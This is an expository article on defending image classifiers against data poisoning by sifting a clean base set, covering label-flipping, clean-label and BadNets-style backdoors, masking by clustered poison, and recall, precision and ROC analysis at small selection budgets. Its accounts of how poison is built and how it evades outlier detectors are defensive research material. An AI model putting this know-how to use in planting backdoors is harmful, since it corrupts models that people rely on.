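# Outlier detection and the selection of clean training data against poisoning: recall, precision and the selection budget

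## Poisoned training data, clean base sets and outlier scores

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters some training examples or adds new ones, and the model learns from them during ordinary training. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a system that learned to recognise computer worms. Datasets have since become too large for anyone to read. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions collected from the Internet. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which control of just 0.01% of a web-scale dataset would have been enough to make a model misclassify a chosen input. The attacker could have gained that control by buying expired web domains to which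 the dataset still pointed.

Many defences against poisoning start from a small set of examples that the defender knows to be clean. When every source of data is suspect, the defender has to find that set inside the poisoned data. Outlier detection, the branch of statistics that looks for unusual points, addresses a slightly different problem, though it seems well suited to the search. Its methods are meant to identify bad points, while the defender needs to find a few points that are almost certainly good.

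### Three kinds of poisoning

Some attackers want to make the model worse at everything, and others want it to get one particular input wrong. Others plant a backdoor, a learned association that makes the model output a class the attacker chose (the target class) whenever a certain pattern (the trigger) appears in the input. The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the target class.

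For a defender who inspects the data rather than the finished model, it matters more which part of an example the attacker has changed. In image classification, a training example is a picture with a label, so an attacker can change the picture, the label or both. Zeng and colleagues sort attacks this way, and the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does the same under other names. From here on, a poisoned point is a training example that an attacker has manipulated in any of these three ways.

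In label flipping, the attacker changes only the label, so an unaltered photograph of a cat is labeled "dog". Zeng and colleagues use a version in which the attacker picks 1,000 cat pictures at random and labels them all "dog".

In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes only the picture, so the label stays true. One form is the clean-label backdoor, in which the attacker adds a faint pattern to correctly labelled photographs of dogs. The model learns to associate the pattern with dogs, and later classifies a truck with the same pattern as a dog. Another form, feature collision, targets a single test picture, such as one photograph of a frog. Features are the numbers that a neural network computes from a picture in order to classify it. The attacker adjusts the pixels of a dog photograph until its features nearly match those of the frog, while a person still sees a dog. A model trained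 on such pictures tends to classify the frog as a dog. Clean-label attacks suit situations in which outsiders supply the data but somebody else labels it. NIST gives the example of malware samples, which anyone can submit to a threat-intelligence service and which antivirus software then labels.

The standard backdoor corrupts both the image and its label. In BadNets, the 2017 attack that began this line of work, the attacker adds a small patch to pictures of trucks, birds and other subjects, and relabels them all "dog".

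This division is a poor guide to how much damage an attack can do. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) study FLIP, a label-flipping attack that plants a backdoor by changing only labels. The attacker first trains models on a conventionally backdoored copy of the data and records how their parameters change, then searches for wrong labels that would move a model's parameters along the same path when it trains on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, changing 3% of the labels made a network classify 99.7% of source-class pictures containing the trigger as the attacker's chosen class. No training picture contained the trigger, so inspecting the pictures could not have revealed it.

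### What a base set is for

A base set is the small set of supposedly clean examples that a defence takes as its reference. Zeng and colleagues distinguish four uses:

- To detect poisoned points, the defender compares each training example with the base set and flags those that do not fit.
- To detect backdoored models, the defender trains several hundred models from the base set, deliberately poisons half of them, and then trains a further classifier to tell the two halves apart.
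- To remove a backdoor, the defender reconstructs a likely trigger, stamps it onto base-set pictures that keep their true labels, and trains the model further until it forgets the association.
- To train robustly, the defender gives each suspect example more or less weight according to whether learning from it helps the model on the base set.

The base set can be small, often 1,000 pictures or fewer, but these defences need it to be very nearly pure.

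Recent work still requires clean data. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector that rebuilds the features of each suspect picture as a blend of clean pictures from the same class, then looks for a pattern in the difference between the original features and the blend. It uses 30 clean pictures per class by default. Six of the eight rival detectors in the paper's comparison also need clean pictures.

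A defender with a trusted source of data can collect a base set from it. There is no such source when the whole dataset comes from web scraping or from a vendor nobody can vouch for. The defender could check examples by hand, but Han and colleagues point out that the work grows in proportion to the number of examples, and that a quick look is not enough when the attacker has designed the pictures to look normal. Their verified set can include examples that an inspector has found to be poisoned, and their method learns from those too. The defender in Dey and Islam's study has the pictures and labels but no trusted examples, and so has to look for clean ones in the suspect dataset itself. Selecting a base set from a dataset that may be poisoned is called sifting.

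Some defences need no base set, but Zeng and colleagues argue that each of these provides one type of defence against particular attacks, whereas a sifted base set can be used in any method that needs one. This is a good argument provided the set is clean. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) follows the same logic. It splits a poisoned dataset, then passes the part judged clean to backdoor-removal methods designed for a clean subset of around 5% of the training data.

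Sifting selects a base set, which only has to serve as a reference. Separating out enough clean data to train the final model is more ambitious and takes a far larger selection, though the aim is not always to find all the clean data. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) describes a benign subset that should carry enough of the information in the clean data without including every clean example.

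### Outlier scores and cut-offs

An unsupervised outlier detector has two parts. The first is a function *s* that gives every point *x* an outlier score *s*(*x*), with higher scores for more anomalous points. "Unsupervised" means that the function uses no examples already marked as clean or poisoned. The second part is a cut-off, a rule that turns the scores into decisions.

Dey and Islam test a simple score. They run every picture through a network to get its features, find the 20 other pictures with the most similar features, and calculate the share of those neighbours that have a different label. A cat labelled "dog" will probably have other cats as neighbours, most of them still labelled "cat", so it scores close to 1, while a correctly labelled cat scores close to 0. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector flags every picture whose label differs from those of most of its neighbours.

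Instead of using a fixed threshold like this one, the defender can take a fixed number of points from the top of the ranking, or a fixed share from the top of each class. In both cases the defender decides how many points to select, which is a more useful question here than how anomalous a point must be. Below, *N* is the number of examples in the dataset and *k* is the selection budget, the number of points the defender decides to select.

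Cleaning training data relies on the premise, stated by NIST, that poisoned samples typically differ from regular ones. This is an assumption about attackers, not a theorem, and an outlier score can reflect only the differences its designer thought to measure.

Suppose, then, that the defender has ranked all *N* points by outlier score. There are two things to do with the ranking.

| | Removal | Sifting |
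|---|---|---|
| Points selected | the *k* highest scores | the *k* lowest scores |
| What the defender does with them | deletes them | uses them as the base set |
| What happens to the other points | the model trains on them | they remain under suspicion |
| The mistake that does the damage | a poisoned point outside the selection | a poisoned point inside the selection |

A perfect ranking, with every poisoned point above every clean one, would solve both the removal task and the sifting task. Real rankings are imperfect, and the same error can matter a great deal for one task and not at all for the other. A poisoned point halfway up the ranking is not removed and corrupts the model, but it is ranked too high to enter a small base set. If a clean but odd picture is at the very top, the removal task loses a good training example, while the sifting task is unaffected. A few well-disguised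 poisoned points at the bottom of the ranking, the clean end, barely change the total that a removal method catches, but they may still be enough to spoil the base set. Zeng and colleagues describe this contrast using recall, the share of all poisoned points that a detector flags, and precision, here the share of the selected base set that is truly clean.

People have usually designed outlier scores to decide which data to remove. Dey and Islam also test a score that measures how much better a picture matches the average features of some other class than those of its own. In their poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, about 92% of the pictures score exactly zero because their own class is the best match. They correctly note that these ties don't affect removal, since no removal budget is large enough to reach them. But anyone who wanted the 1,000 cleanest pictures would have to choose among about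 46,000 tied candidates by some other means.

### A running example

CIFAR-10 has *N* = 50,000 training pictures, with 5,000 in each of ten classes. Suppose an attacker mounts a standard backdoor attack with "dog" as the target class, stamping a patch on 2,500 pictures from the other nine classes and relabeling them as dogs. Zeng and colleagues used this setting, and the model they trained on the poisoned data classified 95.78% of test pictures with the patch as dogs.

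Of the 50,000 pictures in the dataset, 2,500 are poisoned, or 5%. This share is the global poison ratio, written *ε*. All the poisoned pictures are in the dog class, which also holds its original 5,000 pictures, so a third of its 7,500 pictures are poisoned. This share is the within-class poison ratio, written *ε*ₜ, where *t* is the target class.

The two ratios are tied together by simple arithmetic. Suppose the dataset has *C* classes of equal size, and the attacker moves *εN* pictures into the target class from elsewhere. Then

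*ε*ₜ = *εN* / (*N*/*C* + *εN*) = *Cε* / (1 + *Cε*).

With *C* = 10 and *ε* = 0.05, this gives 0.5/1.5, or one third. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned pictures already belong to the target class, so the class does not grow and the ratio is *ε*ₜ = *Cε*. The ratios for the settings in which Zeng and colleagues first compare detectors on CIFAR-10 are as follows.

| Attack on the dog class | Poisoned pictures | Share of the dataset (*ε*) | Share of the dog class (*ε*ₜ) |
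|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, cat to dog | 1,000 | 2% | 16.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor, or feature collision | 500 | 1% | 10% |
| Standard backdoor | 2,500 | 5% | 33.3% |

Only when the attacker spreads the poison evenly over all the classes do the two ratios coincide.

Papers do not always report both the global and the within-class poisoning rate. Yang and colleagues give both for clean-label attacks, but only the global rate for attacks that change labels. Some of these label-changing attacks poison 5% of CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training pictures, like CIFAR-10, but divides them into a hundred classes of 500. If all 2,500 relabelled pictures go into one class, about 83% of that class is poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the same 5% leaves genuine pictures in a clear majority in the target class.

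The within-class figure usually matters most for sifting, because a base set normally needs examples of every class, including the one under attack. In the running example, a defender who picks 100 pictures at random from the dog class should expect about 33 to be poisoned.

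## Why an ordinary point is not always clean, and an unusual point not always poisoned

Instead of picking 100 dog pictures at random, the defender could pick the 100 with the lowest outlier scores. This helps only if the poisoned pictures are the anomalous ones. Anyone with the dataset can measure how typical a picture is by comparing it with the others, but whether it is clean depends on its history, which the dataset doesn't record.

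### What counts as an outlier

The statistician Hawkins defined an outlier in 1980 as an observation so different from the others as to "arouse suspicions that it was generated by a different mechanism". The deviation is visible, but the observer has to infer the mechanism. Olteanu, Rossi and Yger (2023) point out in *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* that Hawkins recognised two sources of outliers. Some are extreme values from a single heavy-tailed distribution, and others come from a separate distribution that has contaminated the data. Poison is contamination, whereas a genuine photograph of a very rare breed of dog is only an extreme value.

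*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) defines an anomaly as a point *x* for which *p*⁺(*x*) ≤ *τ*, where *p*⁺ is the probability density of normal data and *τ* is a small threshold. The review mentions that some authors use separate words for points that come from outside the normal data and rare points within it. In a collection of cats, they would call a dog an anomaly and a LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, an outlier. The review then drops the distinction because the methods for finding both are essentially the same. That's reasonable for a general survey, but a defender against poisoning needs the distinction because the LaPerm is clean data.

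Here is how four pictures labelled "dog" compare.

| Picture | Typical of genuine dogs? | Clean? | Likely outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary dog | Yes | Yes | Low |
| A genuine dog of a rare breed | No | Yes | High |
| A cat with the wrong label | No | Not if an attacker changed the label | High if the score takes the label into account, otherwise low |
| One of 2,500 pictures with the same patch | No | No | Low if the pictures form a dense cluster |

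The mislabelled cat is an ordinary picture with an ordinary label, and only the combination is odd. The review calls this a contextual anomaly and gives the example of a mean daily temperature below freezing, which is normal in the Antarctic but very strange in the Amazon rainforest. An annotator's mistake and an attacker's label flip can produce exactly the same picture and label, so no score can separate them, though most defenders would want to keep both out of a base set.

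The patched pictures are a harder case. They are anomalies by the formal definition, because genuine dogs almost never carry the patch and *p*⁺ is close to zero there. But the defender doesn't know *p*⁺ and has to estimate it from the poisoned data, whose density is

*p*(*x*) = (1 − *η*) *p*⁺(*x*) + *η* *p*⁻(*x*),

where *p*⁻ is the density of the poison and *η* is its share of the data. According to the review, some well-known unsupervised detectors implicitly assume that anomalies are spread evenly over the whole space. Pictures that share a trigger may not be.

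In the running example, *η* is one third within the dog class. Suppose that genuine dogs have a density of 1 in their own region of feature space, and that the poisoned pictures have a density of 10 in another region. The observed density is then 2/3 among the genuine dogs and 10/3 among the poisoned pictures, five times as high. A score that treats dense regions as normal would rank every poisoned picture as more ordinary than every genuine dog. The 100 pictures ranked cleanest would all be poisoned, compared with about 33 in a random selection of 100.

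Statisticians call this masking, which *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (2023) describes as similar anomalies hiding one another by forming a cluster. *Hierarchical Reference Sets for Robust Unsupervised Detection of Scattered and Clustered Outliers* (2026) tested detectors on two datasets in which all the anomalies were clustered, and most of the detectors had an AUC close to 0.5. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal point, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The paper promotes its own new detector, and its anomalies were not deliberate poison, but the result is what one would expect from the arithmetic.

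### Removing the outliers and keeping the rest

Zeng and colleagues considered the obvious way to use an outlier detector for sifting. If it could filter out every abnormal example, Zeng and colleagues observe, the defender could simply take what was left. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Every poisoned point is an outlier.
2. The detector finds every outlier.
3. Therefore, the remaining points are clean.

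Attackers can violate premise 1. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) examines detectors that train a model on the poisoned data in the usual way, then look for a gap between clean and poisoned examples in the model's features. The gap can be hard to see when there is little poison, and some attackers design their poison to close it.

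The defender's best response is to use their control of the training to force a gap between clean and poisoned data. In a method called confusion training, Qi and colleagues take a small set of clean pictures, give them random labels, and mix them into the training with a heavy weight. The random labels stop the model from learning what dogs and trucks normally look like. They don't interfere with the link between the trigger and the target class, because none of these pictures contains the trigger. The model therefore fails on most of the clean data but still fits most of the poison, which lets the defender tell them apart. The paper reports better results than 14 earlier defences, in tests on 14 attacks and four datasets.

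This is a strong reply for someone who wants to remove poison and already has a little clean data. On CIFAR-10, the method needs a reserved set of about 250 to 2,000 clean pictures. Qi and colleagues suggest that the defender could photograph them, get them from a trustworthy source, or sift them from the poisoned dataset by Zeng and colleagues' method. A defender with no trusted source and no way of making new data has only the last option, and so must already be able to sift clean data from poisoned data before using the method.

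Premise 2 runs into what Olteanu and colleagues, following earlier work, call a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Outliers would be easy to find if we knew what normal data looked like, but to learn that easily we would need to know which points were outliers. A small percentage of bad data can make even simple statistics such as the mean and standard deviation unreliable.

Detectors are also not usually designed to find all the poison. Qi and colleagues describe the standard goal as maximising the true positive rate (another name for recall) while keeping the false positive rate (the share of clean points flagged) below a limit. A detector tuned this way stops when it reaches the limit, even if poison remains. If it catches 95% of the poison in the running example, 125 poisoned pictures are still left among the dogs.

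The defender can respond by flagging many more points. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* notes that a tighter boundary around the normal data generally makes a detector more robust to contamination, but often produces more false alarms. False alarms do little harm to a defender who needs only a base set. Flagging more points catches missed poison that scored just below the cut-off, but not poison in the middle of the region that the detector scores as most normal.

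The conclusion follows if both premises are true. If they are only nearly true, the set the defender selects may not be nearly clean. The poisoned points that escape a detector are the ones it rates as most ordinary, and the defender then selects the most ordinary points, which may include them.

Another objection is that the remaining data, even if clean, will lack rare but genuine examples. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) cites earlier work showing that many features a model needs to generalise appear in only a few training examples. This loss is serious if the defender trains the final model on the remaining data, but matters much less if the data is used only as a base set.

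### Why sifting can discard most of the clean data

Zeng and colleagues distinguish sifting from outlier detection in two ways. First, a defender doesn't need all the clean examples, because a small subset is often enough. They cite defences that work with a clean base set smaller than 1% of the poisoned dataset. Second, outlier detection usually aims for high recall at a given budget, while sifting needs high precision in the points marked as clean. Leaving a clean picture out of the base set does almost no harm as long as there are enough others, but letting a poisoned one in can do a lot. In one of their tests, a single poisoned picture among 100 was enough to disable a detector.

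The running example contains 47,500 clean pictures. A base set of 1,000 needs only about 2% of them, so a sifting method can reject the rest and still select a base set with no poisoned pictures. It can leave out every rare breed, every blurred photograph and every dog that could be mistaken for a cat.

Trying to represent all the clean data can let in poison. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* warns that methods which choose examples to cover the whole dataset are more likely to include poisoned ones, because those are part of the dataset too. A base set needs some variety, but more than the defence requires adds risk without benefit.

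However, being selective helps only if the ranking tends to give poisoned pictures higher scores than clean ones. In the dense-cluster illustration, all the poisoned pictures had lower scores than the genuine dogs. A defender who cautiously cut the selection from 4,000 dogs to 2,000 would raise the poisoned share from 62.5% to 100%.

### Why every method needs an assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no method can avoid this problem without some assumption about the data or the attack. A trigger is a feature that predicts a class, and natural images contain many such features.

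In one experiment, researchers used hats as a trigger. They pasted computer-generated hats onto varying numbers of cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these pictures leaned towards "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Cats in hats are unusual but plausible, so it is not obvious that a detector should flag them.

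Some triggers arise without an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on ordinary ImageNet data classify the picture as "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) also reports patches that work as triggers in networks trained on clean data.

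These are demonstrations rather than a proof, but a simple example shows the logic behind them. Two datasets could be identical down to the last pixel even though the cats in one really wore hats and an attacker added the hats in the other. A detection method uses only the dataset, so it must treat both the same way and will be wrong about one of them, even with more data or a larger network.

A sifting method can partly avoid this problem by leaving out the cats with hats in both cases. But it has to know that the suspicious feature is the hat, rather than the whiskers or the sofa the cat is sitting on. A defender who excluded every picture with a feature that might be a trigger would have no pictures left, so sifting also needs an assumption about which features are suspicious.

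Khaddaj and colleagues propose that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let *g*(*k*) be a model's average output on pictures with a given feature, after training on exactly *k* other pictures that have it. The output here is a measure of how clearly the model favours the correct label. The strength of the feature is then

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*),

the improvement from one more example. The attraction of this assumption is that it is tied to the attack's success. A model that has never seen the trigger should do badly on the poisoned pictures, and a model trained on all of them should do well, so *g* must rise steeply somewhere in between.

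However, the method measures strength at only one point, and the steep part may be elsewhere. Khaddaj and colleagues tested the assumption in eight settings on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 models on random halves of the data for each. In seven settings, the estimated strength separated poisoned from clean pictures with an AUC of at least 0.97. In the eighth, a label-changing backdoor with 5% poison, the AUC was only 0.61. Half of that poison was already enough to teach the model the backdoor, so further examples made no difference. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the AUC to 0.99. But the researchers diagnosed the failure using information a real defender wouldn't have, namely which pictures were poisoned.

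### The assumptions in use

Most of the alternatives below come from Khaddaj and colleagues' review of existing defences. The assumptions about minorities and learning speed come from the work on selecting clean subsets.

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poison is a minority | The attacker fills most of a small class |
| Poison shifts the distribution of the data | The poison resembles natural variation, like the hats |
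| Models learn poison unusually fast | The poisoned examples have no simple pattern in common |
| Poison is separate from clean data in a network's features | The attacker designs the poison to close the gap |
| The trigger has a known form, such as a small change to the pixels | The attacker uses a different form |
| Training on poison doesn't improve accuracy on clean data | A clean-label attack uses correctly labelled pictures, which can help |
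| Common features are enough for good accuracy | The model needs features that only a few examples have |
| The trigger is the strongest feature | Another feature is stronger, or the model has already learned the trigger |

Zeng and colleagues expect a model trained on the clean part of a dataset to do badly on the poisoned part, and vice versa. This might reveal two groups but not which one is clean, so they assume that the poisoned group is the minority. This assumption has to hold within each class as well as overall. It would fail in the CIFAR-100 example, where poisoning 5% of the dataset could leave 83% of the target class poisoned.

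Zeng and colleagues also assume that manipulating pictures or labels shifts the distribution, so a model trained on clean data will make large errors on poisoned examples. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* relies on an apparently opposite observation, that models quickly become confident about poisoned examples. Both can be true because a model trained on poisoned data learns to use the trigger as an easy clue, while the trigger is meaningless to a model trained only on clean data.

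The two assumptions can still lead to opposite choices. If we assume that poison causes large errors, a picture of a dog that a model classifies easily and confidently looks like a good candidate for the base set. If we assume that poison is easy to learn, the same picture is suspicious, and a difficult one is safer. The second assumption makes sense for a backdoor with a simple trigger. There is much less reason to trust it against random label flipping, where the wrong labels have no common pattern for a model to learn quickly.

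## Recall and precision at a selection budget

A researcher who planted the poison can test any outlier score, whatever assumption it is based on, by counting its mistakes. There are several ways to turn that count into a percentage, and a detector that does well on one can do worse than chance on another.

### Four outcomes and three rates

Suppose *P* of the *N* points in a dataset are poisoned, and a detector flags *k* points, of which *T* are poisoned. Each point then belongs in one of four cells, depending on whether it is poisoned and whether it is flagged.

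| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | *T* (true positives) | *k* − *T* (false positives) |
| Not flagged | *P* − *T* (false negatives) | *N* − *P* − *k* + *T* (true negatives) |

Three rates follow from these counts:

- Recall, *R* = *T*/*P*, is the share of the poisoned points that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate, *F* = (*k* − *T*)/(*N* − *P*), is the share of the clean points that it flags.
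- The precision of the flagged list, *T*/*k*, is the share of the flagged points that are poisoned.

Recall depends only on the poisoned column and the false positive rate only on the clean column. If the attacker adds more poison of the same kind, and the scores and cut-off stay the same, neither rate changes. Precision changes because it is calculated from both columns.

The contrast that Zeng and colleagues draw between recall and precision disappears if we apply both measures to the same list. With *k* and *P* fixed, recall is *T* divided by one constant and precision is *T* divided by another, so

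precision = *R* × *P*/*k*.

Suppose that 500 of 5,000 pictures are poisoned and two detectors each flag 400. The first catches 300 poisoned pictures and the second catches 240. The first has higher recall (60% against 48%) and higher precision (75% against 60%). With the budget fixed at 400 flagged pictures, the two measures would rank any set of detectors in the same order. If the budget equals the number of poisoned pictures, recall and precision are equal.

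Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, reach a similar result for a team of investigators who have time for exactly *K* cases. They show that a single rule for combining the available classifiers selects the *K* cases that give both the highest recall and the highest precision. Recall and precision trade off only when the number of selected cases can vary.

Removal and sifting still use different ends of the ranking, and their errors have different consequences. Their budgets also differ, since a defender often removes about as many points as they suspect are poisoned, while a base set may be only 1% or 2% of the data. Recall can be used for sifting, but a value measured at a removal budget is unreliable at a sifting budget.

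### Sifting precision is a negative predictive value

Doctors use two measures of how far they can trust a test result, which Hughes (2020) describes in *On the Binormal Predictive Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*. The positive predictive value is the probability that a person with a positive result has the disease, and the negative predictive value is the probability that a person with a negative result does not.

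If we treat poison as the disease and a flag as a positive result, the precision of a removal list is a positive predictive value. Sifting precision is the negative predictive value of an unusual test that flags almost every example.

A worked example in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) uses fasting blood sugar to diagnose diabetes. With a cut-off of 98 mg/dL, the test has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%. In a population of 1,000 people, 100 of them diabetic, it flags 60 diabetics and 45 healthy people. Of the 895 people with a negative result, 40 are diabetic (about 4.5%), so the negative predictive value is about 95.5%.

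That is less impressive than it sounds, because 90% of the population was healthy to begin with. Hughes points out that predictive values also vary with how common the disease is. If a third of the population had diabetes, like the third of the dog class that is poisoned in the running example, about 17% of the people cleared by the same test would have it. For the same reason, sifting precision is hard to interpret without the poison ratio.

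### What removal leaves behind

A defender who removes suspicious points wants to know how contaminated the remaining set is. Let *ε* be the poison ratio before removal and *b* = *k*/*N* the share of points removed. All quantities must refer to the same pool, either the whole dataset or a single class.

There are *εN* poisoned points at the start. Removal catches a share *R* of them, which leaves (1 − *R*)*εN*. The kept set has (1 − *b*)*N* points in total. Dividing one by the other gives its contamination,

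*c* = *ε*(1 − *R*)/(1 − *b*).

If 500 of 5,000 pictures are poisoned and a detector flags 500 pictures with 90% recall, it catches 450 poisoned pictures and misses 50. About 1.1% of the 4,500 remaining pictures are then poisoned. The formula gives the same answer, 0.1 × 0.1/0.9 ≈ 1.1%.

This 1.1% is an average over the whole kept set. A defender who wants a base set of 100 will take the pictures with the lowest scores, and a recall of 90% at this budget doesn't determine where the 50 missed poisoned pictures rank below the cut-off. If they all rank just below it, the base set is clean, but if they all have the lowest scores, half of the base set is poisoned. To guarantee no more than one poisoned picture among any 100 that remain, the detector would have to miss at most one of the 500, a recall of 99.8%.

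Very small base sets make recall an awkward measure even at the right budget. Suppose that 10% of a 50,000-picture dataset is poisoned and the defender keeps only 2%, or 1,000 pictures. For a contamination of 0.1%, only one poisoned picture can get in. We can rearrange the formula to find the recall this requires:

*R* = 1 − *c*(1 − *b*)/*ε* = 1 − 0.001 × 0.02/0.1 = 99.98%.

Selecting 1,000 of the 50,000 pictures at random flags the other 49,000, which catches 98% of the poison on average. A detector that does better than chance therefore has a recall between 98% and 100%. A detector with 99% recall at this budget still admits 50 poisoned pictures, which make up 5% of its base set.

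The dog class in the running example is just as demanding. A base set of 100 dogs is about 1.3% of the 7,500 pictures labelled "dog". To admit only one of the 2,500 poisoned pictures to the base set, a detector needs a recall of 99.96%, while choosing the 100 pictures at random already gives 98.7% on average.

### Two corners of the ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis for every possible cut-off. With a very high cut-off, the detector flags nothing and both rates are zero, so the curve starts in the lower left corner. As the cut-off falls, the detector flags more points, and the curve climbs to the upper right corner, where the detector flags everything. A random ranking follows the diagonal. The AUC is the area under this curve.

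Removal usually operates near the lower left corner. A defender who keeps 1% of the data as a base set in effect flags the other 99%, and so operates near the upper right.

Costs lead to the same two corners. Provost and Fawcett draw straight lines through points on the ROC plot that have equal expected cost. The slope of such a line is

(cost of a false alarm × share of clean points)/(cost of a miss × share of poisoned points).

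The best cut-off is where the highest line of this slope touches the curve. With 10% poison, and misses and false alarms equally bad, the slope is 9, and a line that steep touches a typical curve near the lower left. If a miss is instead 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the slope is 0.009, and the almost flat line touches near the upper right. If false alarms do no harm, the best policy is to flag every point, which leaves no base set. A defender therefore needs a minimum size for the base set as well as a low tolerance for poison.

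The slope of the curve at any cut-off equals the density of poisoned scores divided by the density of clean scores at that value. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh show this for diseased and healthy people. In their example, the densities at a blood sugar of exactly 98 mg/dL are 0.0539 for diabetic people and 0.0201 for healthy people, so that reading is 2.68 times as likely in a diabetic person as in a healthy one.

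For a base set, we need the ratio for all the scores below a cut-off together. This is the slope of a straight line from the point on the curve to the upper right corner. Statisticians call it the negative likelihood ratio,

*L* = (1 − *R*)/(1 − *F*),

the share of poisoned points below the cut-off divided by the share of clean points below it. In the diabetes example, it is 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. Bayes' theorem then gives the contamination of the base set in the form of odds:

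*c*/(1 − *c*) = *L* × *ε*/(1 − *ε*).

If *L* is 0, the base set is pure. If *L* is 1, it is as contaminated as the original data, so the detector has not helped. If *L* is above 1, choosing at random would have given the defender a cleaner base set. As the base set shrinks, the straight line shortens and its slope approaches that of the curve at the corner, so for a very small base set *L* depends on the ratio of poisoned to clean density at the lowest scores.

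Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh warn that the slope of the curve is very hard to measure because real data gives only a few separate points on it. The slope of the straight line can be calculated from just the counts on either side of one cut-off.

### A better remover that is a worse sifter

As an example, two detectors each score data in which 10% of the points are poisoned. The clean points' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under both detectors. The poisoned points' scores have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2 under detector A, and a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 1 under detector B.

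For normal distributions like these, the AUC is Φ(*μ*/√(1 + *σ*²)), where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the poisoned scores and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. This gives Φ(0.671) for A and Φ(0.672) for B, both about 0.75, so the detectors are equally good by the usual measure.

To remove the top 10% of points, the defender needs the cut-off *t* for which

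0.9 × [1 − Φ(*t*)] + 0.1 × [1 − Φ((*t* − *μ*)/*σ*)] = 0.1.

For A, the solution is *t* = 1.58, and about 5.7% of the clean points and 48% of the poisoned points score above it. For B, *t* is 1.43, and the shares are 7.6% and 31%. A catches about 1.5 times as many poisoned points as B, so it is the better choice for cleaning the data by removal.

The lowest 1% of the ranking gives the opposite result. A's cut-off is −2.40, and about 0.83% of the clean points and 2.57% of the poisoned points fall below it. Since the base set contains 1% of all points, its contamination is 0.1 × 0.0257/0.01, or about 26%. B's cut-off is −2.29, and 1.10% of the clean points but only 0.06% of the poisoned points fall below it, so its contamination is about 0.6%. In a dataset of 50,000 pictures, a base set of 500 would contain about 128 poisoned pictures with A and 3 with B, compared with 50 in a random selection.

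| Share of the data kept | Poisoned share with A | Poisoned share with B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (top 10% removed) | 5.7% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 26% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 71% | 0.3% |

The two ROC curves cross where the detectors flag 38% of the data. Detector A is better for any smaller removal budget, and detector B for any larger one. Provost and Fawcett make the general point that choosing the best ranking usually means choosing the best classifier for the cut-off that will be used.

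A fails because its poisoned scores are so spread out. Many are far above the clean scores, which makes those points easy to remove, but a few are far below. At scores under about −2.2, the density of the poisoned distribution is higher than that of the clean one. There are nine times as many clean points overall, but their density falls so quickly that poisoned points outnumber them at still lower scores.

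Hughes gives a formula for the point where a curve like A's crosses the diagonal. For these distributions, the false positive rate and recall there are both Φ(*μ*/(*σ* − 1)) = Φ(1.5), or 93.3%, so 6.7% of the data remains unflagged. Any smaller base set from A is worse than a random one. The part of the curve below the diagonal is called a hook, and this one would be easy to miss on an ordinary plot. At the 1% budget, A's curve is less than two percentage points below the diagonal.

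The cleanest scores from A are around −0.5, in the middle of the clean distribution, where the density of poisoned points is about a third of the density of clean ones. A narrow band there would be about 3.7% poisoned, which is much lower than at the bottom of A's ranking but several times higher than in the lowest 1% from B. A defender who doesn't know which points are poisoned cannot find this band.

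The hook in this example may be a product of the assumed distributions, because the ROC curve for two normal distributions with different spreads always has a hook at one end. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, a paper on simulating medical diagnosis data, cites earlier work that fitted such curves to reliable datasets and found no hooks. It presents this as a strong sign that the true curves in real medical studies do not have them.

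That may well be right for medicine, where symptoms aren't designed to get past a particular test, but an attacker can design poison to look ordinary. The dense cluster of poison in the earlier masking example would put the whole curve below the diagonal, and that example does not depend on normal distributions. Zeng and colleagues found that several detectors produced base sets more contaminated than a random selection, which can only happen if the curve is below the diagonal at that budget.

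### The normalised corruption ratio

Comparing contamination across attacks is difficult because attackers use different amounts of poison. Zeng and colleagues give the example of random selection from two datasets, one with 5% poison and the other with 20%. The selections will be about 5% and 20% poisoned, although the method is the same. They therefore divide the contamination of the selected set by that of a random selection, and call the result the normalised corruption ratio (NCR):

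NCR = *c*/*ε* × 100%.

An NCR of 0% means a pure base set, and 100% means one no better than chance. Substituting the earlier formula for *c* gives

NCR = (1 − *R*)/(1 − *b*) × 100%.

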